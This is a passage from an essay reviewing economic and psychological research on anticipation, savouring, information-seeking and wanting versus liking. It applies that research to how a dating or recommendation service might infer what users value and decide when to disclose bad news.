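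The news might also be useful. Suppose anyone who hears it can write to somebody else who has a 20% chance of replying. Ruth then gains 0.2 from hearing it, and Hugo loses only 0.1. For a user who puts a weight *w* on hope and 1 − *w* on replies, hearing the news is worth 0.2 and not hearing it is worth 0.3*w*. The service should give the news if *w* is below two-thirds and withhold it if *w* is above, but the user's choices don't show what *w* is.

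This comparison considers a single piece of bad news that the service has already received. The result changes if Hugo knows in advance that the service always reports dead matches, because its silence then means that a reply is coming. He has a 30% chance of becoming certain of a reply and a 70% chance of hearing bad news and writing to someone else, so his average hope is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Ruth's chance of a reply is also 0.44. If the service never reported dead matches, Hugo's average hope and Ruth's chance of a reply would both be 0.30. Hugo would therefore choose the honest rule before writing, but a service acting in his interest would still have a reason to break it once it had bad news to give.

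### How a well-meaning adviser would behave

In *Emotional Agency* (2006), Kőszegi studies this temptation in an adviser who wants exactly what is best for the person they advise. His main example is a doctor. The patient's utility is *w* times the health they expect plus (1 − *w*) times the health they get, so patients with different values of *w* make the same decisions, just as Ruth and Hugo do. Only the doctor knows the patient's outlook, and the doctor can't prove it. The right course is aggressive treatment if the outlook is good enough and palliative care otherwise.

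Recommending treatment therefore gives the patient hope as well as advice. The doctor recommends it down to the point where

*w* × (extra hope from hearing "treat") = (1 − *w*) × (harm from treating wrongly)

and this point always lies below the medically correct one. For a worked case, let the outlook be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, let treatment be right above 0.5, let a wrong choice cost twice the distance from 0.5, and let *w* be one half. The doctor then recommends treatment for every outlook above about 0.28. Patients know that doctors do this, so hearing "treat" cheers them less than it would from a doctor who followed the medical rule, and hearing "palliative care" frightens them more. Their average well-being is about 0.45, against 0.50 under the medical rule. The more patients care about hope, the worse the advice gets and the less hope they have on average.

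Naive patients, who take every recommendation at face value, do better by this measure, because they get the extra hope without the suspicion. Their health is still worse than it would be with honest advice.

Advisers behave differently if they can prove what they know. In *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) ask how much a policy maker should tell an ill-informed citizen whose beliefs affect their well-being, and show that a utility function built on standard revealed preference can't be used to answer the question. In their model, as Kőszegi describes it, an expert who is sure to have the information ends up disclosing everything. The expert wants to pass on the best news, so silence suggests that the news is worse than that. The expert therefore also wants to pass on the next best news, and so on down to the worst.

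Kőszegi shows that this no longer holds once the expert might not know. The expert can then conceal bad news, because silence could also mean ignorance. If every outlook is equally likely and there is no decision to make, an expert who has a 50% chance of knowing will conceal roughly the worst 41% of outlooks. At 90% the figure is 24%, and it reaches zero only at 100%. When the person does have a decision to make, the expert may also disclose very bad news to prevent a serious mistake, while still hiding news that is only fairly bad. For example, a dating service that followed this policy would not tell a user that a match had no future until the user was about to book a flight to meet them.

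Kőszegi's remedy is to commit to a rule in advance. He thinks professional norms may partly achieve this, but experts are often valuable because nobody can write down what they should do in each case. Commitment may be easier for software, since a service can publish a simple rule such as "we always tell you when a match has left" and build it into the code. The service also doesn't need to know *w* to choose the rule, because Ruth, Hugo and everyone in between would choose the same one, as long as hope is proportional to the odds and users understand the rule. The value of *w* matters when the service decides case by case, or when users don't know what its silence means.

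### Breaking the news slowly

An adviser can also choose when to speak. Duraj and He (2024), in *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news*, model someone who feels pleasure or pain when their expectations change. Savouring instead depends on how good the prospect looks now, regardless of how it looked before. For the person in this model, splitting news into two smaller pieces makes good news more pleasant and bad news more painful.

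Suppose the feeling news produces is the square root of the size of the change in the probability of success, positive for good news and negative for bad, and that this probability starts at 50%. Learning the truth all at once is then worth zero on average. Now suppose the probability first either falls to zero or rises to 75%, and from 75% it later goes to either 100% or zero. This is worth about +0.20 on average, because good news comes in steps and bad news comes all at once. If bad news comes in steps and good news all at once, the average is about −0.20.

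Waiting for a reply works the other way. Each day of silence makes a reply slightly less likely, while a reply ends the uncertainty at once. In Duraj and He's example, a student waiting to hear from a summer program sets up a filter that holds all its emails until the end of the week. A dating service could offer such a filter.

Yet a kind adviser who knows the truth and can't commit to a rule may be unable to deliver good news gradually. In the example, telling the person bad news straight away causes a disappointment of 0.71. Raising their hopes to 75% first brings a pleasure of 0.50 and then a disappointment of 0.87, for a net loss of only 0.37, so the adviser will lie out of kindness. People who understand this stop believing encouraging messages, and Duraj and He prove that if losses hurt no more than equal gains please, nobody ends up better off than if the adviser had said nothing.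 With one chance to speak and even odds, honest encouragement becomes possible again only when losses hurt at least 2.4 times as much as equal gains please, because lying is then no longer kind.

The experimental support is mixed. Duraj and He report that Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2020) found that 59% of subjects chose gradual news over an early answer when good news came in steps, but only 40% did when bad news came in steps. However, two other experiments reached opposite conclusions about which kind of gradual news people prefer.

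### Attitudes to news as evidence

Choices about useless news are one of the three signs of anticipation, but Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, prove that these choices reveal less than a learner might expect. They consider a person whose utility *u*(p) depends on the probability p they give to some event. The person updates p correctly and picks sources of information to maximise the average of *u*.

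Subtracting any multiple of p from *u* doesn't change which source a person chooses. Correct beliefs average out to the starting belief whatever the source, so the subtraction changes the value of every source by the same amount. For example, one user hopes for a reply and has *u* = p², while another wrote out of politeness, dreads a reply, and has *u* = p² − 2p. If the chance of a reply is 30%, finding out now raises the hopeful user's average utility from 0.09 to 0.30 and the dreading user's from −0.51 to −0.30. Both gain 0.21, so both would turn on a feature that told them immediately. Choices that affect the chance of a reply would distinguish the two users, because only the hopeful one would choose to make a reply more likely. But those are choices about outcomes, and they can't show whether a person wants the reply itself or the hope of getting one.

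The model can describe people who always avoid news or always seek it, but Eliaz and Spiegler also show that it can't describe a patient who wants every test when fairly sure of being healthy and none when fairly sure of being ill. For someone almost certain of being healthy, a test could usually settle whether they are and occasionally leave them at any intermediate level of doubt. If they prefer complete information to all such tests, they must prefer finding out to remaining in doubt, whatever the level of doubt. The model therefore implies that they would also want complete information when they expect to be ill. For related reasons, it can't describe a reader who prefers a left-leaning newspaper to a neutral one and a neutral one to a right-leaning one.

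These results matter because people often avoid bad news. Eliaz and Spiegler cite a 1998 study by Caryn Lerman and colleagues, in which 46% of people tested for mutations linked to breast cancer declined to receive their results. A learner that fitted the standard model of anticipation to patients like these might infer the wrong preferences even with plenty of data.

Eliaz and Spiegler consider three ways to repair the model rather than concluding that anticipation has no effect on attitudes to news. They favour dropping the assumption that people update their beliefs correctly. In one example, a person treats every source as completely reliable, so their choices between sources reveal which beliefs they like. Another repair is to let utility depend on what the person believed before. Eliaz and Spiegler object that no choice could compare the same belief reached from two different starting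 points, but Duraj and He's model has this form and makes predictions that an observer could check. In an earlier version of their paper, *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019), Duraj and He give an example in which the way people choose to get the news suggests what they are hoping for. A candidate wins a debate only by getting through every minute without a gaffe. A supporter who isn't too averse to losses will watch live to enjoy each small success, whereas an opponent will wait for the result.

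### Goals and mistakes

Nearly everyone in these models is rational, and the learner takes this as given. Economists have traditionally made the same assumption when judging how well off people are. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe the usual method as observing choices "under the maintained hypothesis of 100 percent rationality". Without that assumption, many more explanations fit the same choices.

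Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all their errors and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Many different pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour. If Hugo checks for replies forty times a day, all of these fit perfectly:

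- He wants to check forty times a day, and is good at getting what he wants.
- He hates checking forty times a day more than anything, and always does the thing he hates most.
- He wants nothing at all, and checks from habit.

Watching Hugo in more situations doesn't help, because we can adjust each explanation to fit whatever he does next. The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but that fails here, and the paper's title refers to this failure. Each of these odd explanations is only a line or two longer than a description of Hugo's behaviour. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so the true one can't be much simpler and may well be more complicated.

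Armstrong and Mindermann's problem adds to Kőszegi's. Assuming that people are perfectly rational would remove the confusion between goals and errors, but Ruth and Hugo would still look the same. Without that assumption, the same choices could also come from a user who values replies and greatly overestimates the odds of getting one, or from a user who wants to stop checking but can't. A service would want to treat all four users differently.

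### What could tell Ruth from Hugo

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake and what counts as a preference. It can't get these from observation alone. A designer might assume, for instance, that people who regret an evening of checking made a mistake, or that a choice people stand by after learning the facts reflects what they want. Both seem reasonable to me as starting points in ordinary life, but a designer has to defend them as assumptions.

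Either assumption could be wrong for a particular user, since people sometimes regret an evening only because they slept badly.

Asking users to choose a setting in advance would not distinguish Ruth from Hugo. If the setting were "tell me when a match has left", both would turn it on, for the same reason they both preferred the honest rule. Their choices would give the service a good policy but would not reveal what either of them values. Choices about news they can't use would help if Hugo's hopes are not proportional to the odds. Choices made for them by a close friend who knew the match had left would also help, but only as far as the friend understood them.

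The most direct evidence would come from asking people. In Caplin and Leahy's model, as Eliaz and Spiegler describe it, patients tell the doctor what kind of person they are before the doctor decides what to reveal. A service could also ask users how they feel while they wait, and compare those who have heard that a match has left with those who haven't. Hugo's mood should drop at the news, but Ruth's should not. This assumes that reported moods track how people feel, which choices can't confirm. The service would also have to ask during the week, because by the end of it neither Ruth nor Hugo would have a reply, and Hugo would no longer be hoping for one.

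## Experiments in which subjects give up reward for advance news

Hugo, whose hope is proportional to the odds, doesn't care how early he hears news he can't use. Experiments on non-instrumental information test whether people and animals are also indifferent, and most of the subjects are not.

In a typical experiment, the subject chooses between two options with the same chance of the same reward after the same wait. One option immediately gives a signal that shows whether the reward is coming. The other gives a meaningless signal, so the subject has to wait to find out. The choice can't affect the reward, so any preference must come from something that happens before it arrives. In a stricter version, the informative option also gives less reward, which measures how much reward the subject will give up for the news.

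Subjects might want advance news because they enjoy looking forward to the outcome (savouring), but they might also dislike uncertainty or be curious. Researchers try to separate these reasons by changing the length of the wait, the odds, and whether the outcome is pleasant.

### Monkeys and pigeons

*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential version that Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka ran with macaques. A thirsty monkey looked at one of three coloured targets and a little later got a large or small drink of water. After one target, a shape always showed which drink was coming. After another it did so half the time, and after the third it never did. The monkeys strongly preferred always being informed to being informed half the time, and preferred that to never being informed.

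Those monkeys gave up no water for advance news, but pigeons will give up a lot of food for it. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (2016) describes the standard design. When the bird chooses the left option, it sees either a red light for ten seconds followed by food (20% of the time) or a blue light followed by nothing (80%). When it chooses the right option, it sees a green or yellow light, and either one leads to food half the time. The right option provides food two and a half times as often, but pigeons tend to choose the left. In *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* (2023), every bird came to choose the option with less food more than 70% of the time. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* (2017), birds earned an average of 51 food rewards over their last five sessions when the lights were informative and 92 when they weren't.

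In a 1990 experiment with pigeons by Marcia Spetch and colleagues, the better option was certain to deliver food. The pigeons chose it when the delay before the food was short, but shifted towards a 50% chance of food with a signal as the delay got longer. Iigaya and colleagues reproduce the results for four birds, which differed widely. Some pecked vigorously throughout the wait after a signal that food was coming, but were fairly quiet while waiting for food that had been certain from the start.

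The effect of delay is hard to explain if the birds want information for its own sake, because a signal resolves the same amount of uncertainty whether the food is five seconds away or fifty. Bad news also seems to matter less to them than good news. Changing the time between the bad signal and the end of the trial did not affect the birds' preference, although the bad signal is just as informative as the good one. The preference weakened when experimenters delayed the signals themselves, which left less time to enjoy good news.

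Not every species behaves this way. González-Barriga and Orduña (2024), in *Rats’ performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*, found that rats chose the option with more food. Macías, Machado and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards*, found that pigeons also like signals that indicate only how long they must wait for food. The food always came in that experiment, but a signal for a short wait is also a kind of good news.

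### How surprise could boost savouring

Loewenstein's model of savouring can't explain these choices on its own. If savouring is proportional to the odds, a 50% chance of food is worth half as much as certain food, with or without a signal. Iigaya and colleagues propose that surprising good news increases savouring for the rest of the wait.

In their model, a signal that a reward of size *R* will arrive after a delay *T* is worth

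Q = ηA + B

A = R · (e^(−γT) − e^(−νT)) / (ν − γ)

B = R · e^(−γT)

B is the discounted value of the reward, and A adds up the savouring during the wait. Here γ is a discount *rate*, so a higher γ means faster discounting, and ν determines how steeply anticipation rises as the reward approaches. The weight on savouring, η, is fixed in Loewenstein's model. In this one it depends on surprise:

η = η₀ + c · |surprise|

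The base weight is η₀ and the gain is *c*. Surprise, which neuroscientists call a reward prediction error, is the difference between how good the future looks just after the signal and just before it.

Certain food brings no surprise, so it is worth η₀A + B. With the signalled 50% option, the good signal is worth Q and the bad one is worth nothing, so before seeing either the bird values the option at Q/2. The good signal raises this to Q, a surprise of Q/2. Putting that into the formula for Q gives

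Q = (η₀ + cQ/2) · A + B, so Q = (η₀A + B) / (1 − cA/2)

and the option is worth half of this.

Iigaya and colleagues illustrate their model with R = 1, γ = 1, ν = 0.5, η₀ = 3 and c = 3. At a delay of 2, A is 2 × (e^(−1) − e^(−2)), or about 0.465, and B is about 0.135. Certain food is worth 3 × 0.465 + 0.135 = 1.53. The good signal is worth 1.53 / (1 − 0.698) = 5.06, because surprise raises the weight on savouring from 3 to 10.6. The signalled 50% option is therefore worth half of 5.06, or 2.53.

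| Delay (arbitrary units) | Certain food | Signalled 50%, no boost | Signalled 50%, with boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 0.77 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

At very short delays there is little time for savouring, so guaranteed food is better. The signalled option is better at delays between about 0.5 and 3.1. At longer delays, discounting reduces the value of savouring, and guaranteed food is better again. This second reversal is a new prediction, and there is little evidence for it, as only one of the four pigeons seemed to show it.

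The result depends heavily on the gain. With a gain of 4 instead of 3, the signalled option at a delay of 2 would be worth about 11, because surprise raises the value of the signal, which makes the signal more surprising. The good signal is a bigger surprise when the chance of reward is 20%, and the original numbers then give no finite value at a delay of 2. At a delay of 0.5 the value is finite, and the signalled 20% option is worth 1.90, compared with 0.82 for an unsignalled 50% chance. Iigaya and colleagues acknowledge this instability and offer versions in which the boost levels off. They say these versions behave in much the same way, so the pigeon data support the general idea of a boost more than any particular formula for it.

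### Waiting for a picture

The model predicts that people should want useless news more when they have longer to wait. Iigaya and colleagues tested this on 14 heterosexual men, using erotic pictures of women as the reward because participants could enjoy them immediately, unlike money. Each man had a 50% chance of seeing a picture after 2.5, 7.5, 20 or 40 seconds, and chose whether to find out straight away if it was coming. On average, the men had no clear preference at the two shorter delays but preferred to know at the two longer ones. A second experiment, with 31 new participants and delays in random order, gave the same pattern.

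The researchers fitted their model to these choices and found that seeing no picture was about as bad for participants as seeing one was good. The men seemed to savour the picture after a good signal and dread its absence after a bad one. In the fitted model, savouring and dread roughly cancel at short delays, but savouring outweighs dread at longer ones because dread is concentrated in the last few seconds of a wait. This explains why the preference appeared only at delays of ten seconds or more.

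Neither option made a picture more likely, so the men gave up nothing for the news. This design keeps the outcome fixed, but it also limits what the choices can reveal. In the version of the model that the researchers fitted, the difference in value between knowing and not knowing is

c · (A₊ + A₋) / 2

where A₊ is the savouring of a picture and A₋, which is negative, is the dread of seeing none. The value of seeing the picture has cancelled out, and so has the base weight on savouring. The gain and the value of the picture also appear only as a product, so exciting pictures with a small boost would produce the same choices as dull pictures with a large one. The choices can therefore support the existence of a boost without showing how much of the total value comes from anticipation.

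In *The value of what's to come*, Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020) repeated the task with 39 men in a brain scanner. The delays ranged from 1 to 40 seconds, and the chance of a picture was 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95%. The men again wanted early news more when the wait was longer. The odds had no consistent effect across the group because the men responded to them in different ways.

The researchers then used each man's choices to predict how his savouring would rise and fall during a wait. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that other studies link to the value of options, matched this prediction better than it matched the expected value of the picture. A dopamine-rich part of the midbrain responded to the change in prospects when a signal appeared. The hippocampus, which is involved in memory and imagining the future, responded to surprise and stayed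 more active through the wait after good news than after an uninformative signal. It also seemed to link the other two areas, and the link tended to be stronger in men whose choices implied a larger boost (correlation 0.37).

These results make the model more believable, since brain activity during the wait could have differed from the pattern that the choices implied. But the scans don't show that the men enjoyed waiting. The evidence for that is their informal remarks that a good signal made them more excited. The researchers accept that their model has other possible psychological interpretations.

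### Do people just dislike not knowing?

Someone who finds uncertainty unpleasant would also give up reward to end it, and would give up more to end a long period of uncertainty than a short one. Dislike of uncertainty therefore explains the effect of delay as well as savouring does. The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for bad outcomes. Early news of a bad outcome gives people more time to dread it, so they should sometimes prefer not to know if anticipation drives their choices, but should still want to know if dislike of uncertainty does.

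Zhu, Xiang and Ludvig (2017), in *Information Seeking as Chasing Anticipated Prediction Errors*, tested this with 69 people and a 20-second wait. Participants chose early news 72% of the time when the possible outcomes were an erotic picture or a neutral one, 60% when they were erotic or gruesome, and 43% when they were gruesome or neutral. This fits anticipation better than a general dislike of uncertainty, although 43% isn't reliably below chance. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest that people are drawn to an option when they imagine the moment of good news, and that they imagine good news more readily than bad. However, with fixed weights, their equation predicts a weaker preference as the wait gets longer, the opposite of what happened in the picture experiments.

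Embrey, Liew and colleagues (2020), in *Do you want to know a secret?*, got results that favour aversion to uncertainty as the explanation. Forty students who stood to win or lose small sums chose early news 63% of the time, regardless of the delay or whether they faced a gain or a loss. In another experiment, the possible outcomes were silence or ten seconds of screeching microphone feedback. Participants were indifferent when the wait was one or two seconds, but chose to know nearly three-quarters of the time when it was 40 or 80 seconds. With chocolate as the reward, the share choosing to know rose from about 44% to about 71% over the same range. *Comparing Anticipation and Uncertainty-Penalty Accounts of Noninstrumental Information Seeking* (2022) reports three experiments with similar results. The appeal of early news stayed flat or rose with delay, and hardly depended on whether the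 outcome was good or bad.

The microphone experiment is less damaging to the savouring model than it looks. Iigaya and colleagues had to treat the absence of a nice picture as bad. If the absence of a horrible noise is likewise good, people can savour the coming silence, and the model predicts the same rising curve as before. This assumption reconciles the model with the result but makes the model harder to test, because a researcher would need to know in advance which outcomes people regard as good. Iigaya and colleagues also cite two other studies in which people's desire for advance news did depend on whether the outcome was pleasant. In one of them, people avoided news of unpleasant outcomes.

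In 2019, researchers at Columbia University found a better way to distinguish between the explanations. They gave 257 people pairs of lotteries and paid out the sum of the two prizes. Participants could learn only one prize in advance. Suppose one lottery pays between 130 and 290 points and the other between 260 and 340. Someone who wants to reduce uncertainty about their total should look at the first prize, because it varies more, while someone who wants something nice to think about should look at the second, because it is likely to be bigger.

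About 71% of participants leaned towards looking at the more uncertain prize and about 72% towards looking at the larger one, with roughly half showing both tendencies. When 140 of them faced losses instead, they tended to look at the smaller expected loss, though less consistently. The boosted savouring model also failed this test, because it treats the total as a single reward and so predicts that everyone will look at the more uncertain prize. The researchers' own model lets people savour each prize separately and assumes that savouring rises faster than the probability of getting the prize. This kind of departure from proportional hope would distinguish Hugo from Ruth.

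### Curiosity and attention

Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, use questions to explain both why people seek news and why they avoid it. At any moment, a person is aware of a limited number of questions, assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each, and gives each some share of their attention. An information gap is a question the person is aware of but can't answer. Golman and Loewenstein suppose that such gaps are unpleasant and that curiosity is the wish to close them.

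In their theory, finding something out also makes people think about it more. In their example, a professor is curious how many students liked her course, but she may leave her teaching ratings unopened if she expects the answer to be painful and doesn't want to dwell on it. She may do this even if her beliefs aren't too optimistic, whereas people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model protect overly optimistic beliefs. If the theory is right, drawing attention to a question should affect how much people want the answer, even when the stakes stay the same. Later experiments in *The Demand for and Avoidance of Information* support predictions of this kind.

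Curiosity also seems to fade quickly. *Impatience for information* reports two experiments with 2,406 people in which participants were much less willing to obtain information if it would be delayed. They were impatient regardless of how they expected to feel after learning the answer. This impatience is hard to explain by savouring and suggests that curiosity works more like a passing urge.

Larger recent experiments have measured how much people will pay for advance news. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, gave 565 people and four monkeys nearly the same task. Each offer showed four possible rewards, and some offers came with early news of which one the subject would get. People gave up about one cent per choice for the news, or 17% of the average reward. The monkey the paper uses as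 an example gave up 16% of its juice. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (2024) found that people also give up money for news when they have to learn the odds by trying the options.

Both people and monkeys in the experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues valued news more when the possible rewards were more spread out. They gave up more reward for news about an even chance of a large or small reward than for news about a gamble that gave a middling reward half the time and a large or small one otherwise. News about the second gamble carries more information, as information theory measures it, but its rewards are typically closer to the average. The value of news also rose with uncertainty in people who disliked risk, which suggests that liking early news is distinct from liking gambles.

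People paid 1.06 cents for news about uncertain rewards, but they also paid 0.72 cents for "news" about rewards that were already certain, which told them nothing. About two-thirds of the price may therefore have been for something other than finding out. The researchers suggest that some people wanted confirmation that they would get their money. Participants also received all their winnings together at the end of the experiment, so it is hard to see what they would have been savouring after each choice.

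### Holidays and feeds

The longest wait in these experiments was 80 seconds, whereas people may look forward to a holiday for months. The fitted numbers can't be carried over to waits that long. In the first picture experiment, participants discounted the future at about 4% per second, and at that rate a picture five minutes away would be worth about six millionths of one available now. Iigaya and colleagues point out that people adapt their discounting to the timescale of a task, so at most the shape of the curve might carry over.

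People waiting for a picture also have less to do than people waiting for a holiday. Participants sat in front of a screen, and an early signal at least gave them something to think about. Someone waiting for a holiday can read about the place, plan meals and talk to friends without any news, and usually already knows that the trip is coming. The boosted savouring model would predict extra pleasure after unexpected good news, such as a free upgrade, but the experiments can't show whether that pleasure would last for weeks.

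Refreshing a social media feed brings new posts almost at once, and participants in the picture, chocolate and noise experiments had little or no preference for early news when the wait was only one or two seconds. This kind of savouring is therefore a poor explanation for why people keep refreshing, and curiosity is a better one. In the six experiments of *Metacognition of curiosity*, 579 people underestimated how often they would seek useless information. Someone who checks a feed forty times in an evening may have expected to check it ten times, and the extra checks aren't good evidence that they were looking forward to anything.

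Services that involve long waits could run a version of these experiments. A travel company could offer customers who can no longer change their booking the chance to learn early which of two equally priced rooms they will get. If they were keener to know three months before the trip than the night before, that would suggest that they valued having longer to look forward to the room, or disliked a longer period of doubt. Making one room clearly nicer, or letting customers learn about only one part of the trip, as in the Columbia experiment, would help to separate these explanations. The company still wouldn't learn how much customers valued the holiday itself, because they would be going whichever option they chose.

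## Experiments and surveys that compare wanting, waiting and enjoying

Researchers can ask people how they feel before, during and after an event instead of relying on their choices. Kahneman and colleagues call the pleasure or pain of a single moment instant utility. Total utility is the sum of instant utility over an episode, and remembered utility is how good or bad people later judge the episode to have been. Total and remembered utility would match if memory were accurate, but they often differed in the experiments, and people chose based on what they remembered.

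### Choosing the more painful trial

In one of these experiments, 32 people held a hand in cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to 15°C without telling them. Each person then had to choose one trial to repeat, and 69% chose the long one, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and more.

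Participants recorded their pain throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them it fell clearly as the water warmed, from an average of 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90, and 17 of these chose the long trial. Only five of the other 11 did. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, which predicts how bad an episode will seem in memory by averaging its worst moment and its last. If the 21 felt worst at 60 seconds, the rule gives

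Short trial: (8.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 8.5

Long trial: (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45

so the long trial leaves the better memory. But it also involves more pain in total. If the pain fell steadily over the last 30 seconds, those seconds added about 6.45 × 30, or 194, units of pain (one unit being a second at level 1).

Nobody described the extra half-minute as pleasant. In related experiments, people who compared a long and a short trial on paper almost always picked the short one. Choosing the long trial therefore most resembles a forecasting error. Participants predicted how a trial would feel next time from their memory of it, which barely reflected how long it had lasted.

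Ratings that people give afterwards have the same weakness. In a study of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer than necessary for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before, and the patients given the extra minute rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. A recommender trained on next-morning ratings might learn to end an evening well without improving the rest of it. But colonoscopies are short and patients undergo them passively, so memories of a two-week holiday may work differently.

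### Rats that like sugar but don't seek it

People can also pursue something without expecting to enjoy it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that the brain produces wanting and liking through partly separate mechanisms. Researchers measure liking in a rat by watching its face, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In one experiment, a toxin removed 98–99% of the dopamine from the parts of the brain being studied. The rats no longer ate or drank on their own, and pursued no other reward. When researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats still licked their lips as much as normal rats. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, without any sign that they liked it more.

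Another experiment used a metal rod that gave mild but painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after touching it once or twice. The researchers stimulated some rats' amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, during their encounters with the rod. Those rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks still hurt. This is a clear case of wanting something without enjoying it. An observer who relied on revealed preference would conclude that the rats liked being shocked.

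The human evidence is less clear but supports the same conclusion. Parkinson's patients, who lack dopamine, can be apathetic about food and still give normal ratings to chocolate and milkshakes. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. In one laboratory study, cocaine users pressed a button for a tiny dose of the drug more often than a button for salt water. They insisted that both buttons gave them a placebo and that they were pressing them equally, so asking them what they wanted would not have revealed the difference.

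Robinson and Berridge also report that a cue followed by a reward half the time can attract rats more strongly than a cue that is always followed by one. A refresh button that only sometimes brings up something good is a little like the unreliable cue. If the comparison holds, people could keep pressing it without savouring anything or being very curious. But their theory was originally about drugs, and most of the evidence for extending it to other habits comes from people with serious problems, so it may explain little about ordinary users.

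Moors (2014), in *Dissociations registered in different behavioral channels may point at conflicting wantings*, argues that apparent splits between wanting and liking may be conflicts between two wants, each with its own liking. This explanation seems more plausible for someone scrolling at midnight, who may want both company and sleep, than for a rat drawn to an electrified rod, because it is hard to think of a second pleasure that would attract the rat.

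Wanting also seems to involve more than dopamine. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, volunteers who took naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, gave lower ratings of how much they wanted everyday items. Robinson and Berridge accept that other chemicals contribute. A designer could ignore the chemistry, because what matters for learning preferences is that wanting can increase while pleasure stays the same.

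### Losing a prize and then winning it

Ab Litt, Uzma Khan and Baba Shiv looked for a similar split in healthy people in *Lusting while loathing* (2010). Rigoglioso (2009) describes their first experiment. Participants solved puzzles for a gift that would supposedly go to the top quarter of performers, but the researchers picked the winners at random. Those who lost were willing to pay more for the gift in a shop than those who won. Those who lost then did a second set of tasks, and all of them won the gift. When the researchers offered to swap it for something of equal value, they were significantly more likely to accept than the people who had won the first time.

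MarketingProfs, summarising an article about Khan's work, describes a study in which the prize was a gift card for an electronics shop. People who failed at first said they would pay 43% more for the card than people who hadn't failed, but only 22% of them kept it once they had it. In the second experiment in *Lusting while loathing*, people who didn't get a reward they expected were more likely to choose a similar item, but rated it less favourably. This split between choice and rating was strongest in people who feel emotions less intensely.

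These results look like wanting something without enjoying it, but they are weaker evidence than the results in rats. The first experiment measured liking by whether people swapped the gift, but swapping is also a choice, and people can make it for reasons other than disliking the gift. Someone might give up a gift card because it reminds them of failing, or because they wanted to win and now have. The ratings in the second experiment measure liking more directly.

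Losing something doesn't always make people want it more, either. In *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, 28 people rated how much they wanted everyday items before and after a game in which they won half of them. Their desire for the items they won fell, but their desire for the items they lost didn't change. Perhaps few of them had much wanted items like pick-up sticks in the first place. If losing does increase wanting for holidays, a travel site could get more clicks by showing people villas that have just sold out, and those clicks would overstate how much people would enjoy staying there.

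### Choosing against expected happiness

People also choose things that they don't expect to make them happiest, without any failure or compulsion. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, put hypothetical decisions to 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room, students, and a representative sample of American adults. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. For each decision, most respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers agreed 83% of the time.

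When they disagreed, they usually did so in the same direction. Among students who expected one option to make them happier than the other, the results included these:

| Decision | Expected the first to make them happier but chose the second | The reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Following a passion or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| A sociable college or a selective one | 22% | 3% |
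| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the fare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit as a check, since there is little reason to choose an apple except to enjoy it. Respondents also predicted how each option would affect other parts of their lives. Their own expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices. After allowing for it, the factors that best explained their choices were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status.

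The simplest reading of these answers is that people care about some outcomes for reasons other than how happy they will feel. The design can't detect forecast errors, because participants never experienced either option, and it doesn't measure the pleasure of looking forward. The pattern also doesn't look like wanting without enjoyment, since few people feel a strong urge to choose "practical career" on a questionnaire. Their real choices might differ, but careless answers are unlikely to explain the pattern, because they should go both ways about equally. A system that acted on expected happiness instead of choice would overrule people about one time in six.

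### How the wait feels

In *Waiting for Merlot*, Kumar, Killingsworth and Gilovich (2014) compared how people felt while waiting for experiences, such as concerts and ski trips, and for material goods, such as clothes and laptops. In the first study, 97 students each thought of something they would soon buy and rated the wait from −4 (extremely unpleasant) to 4 (extremely pleasant). The average rating was 2.64 for experiences and 1.37 for goods, although the two kinds of purchase cost about the same.

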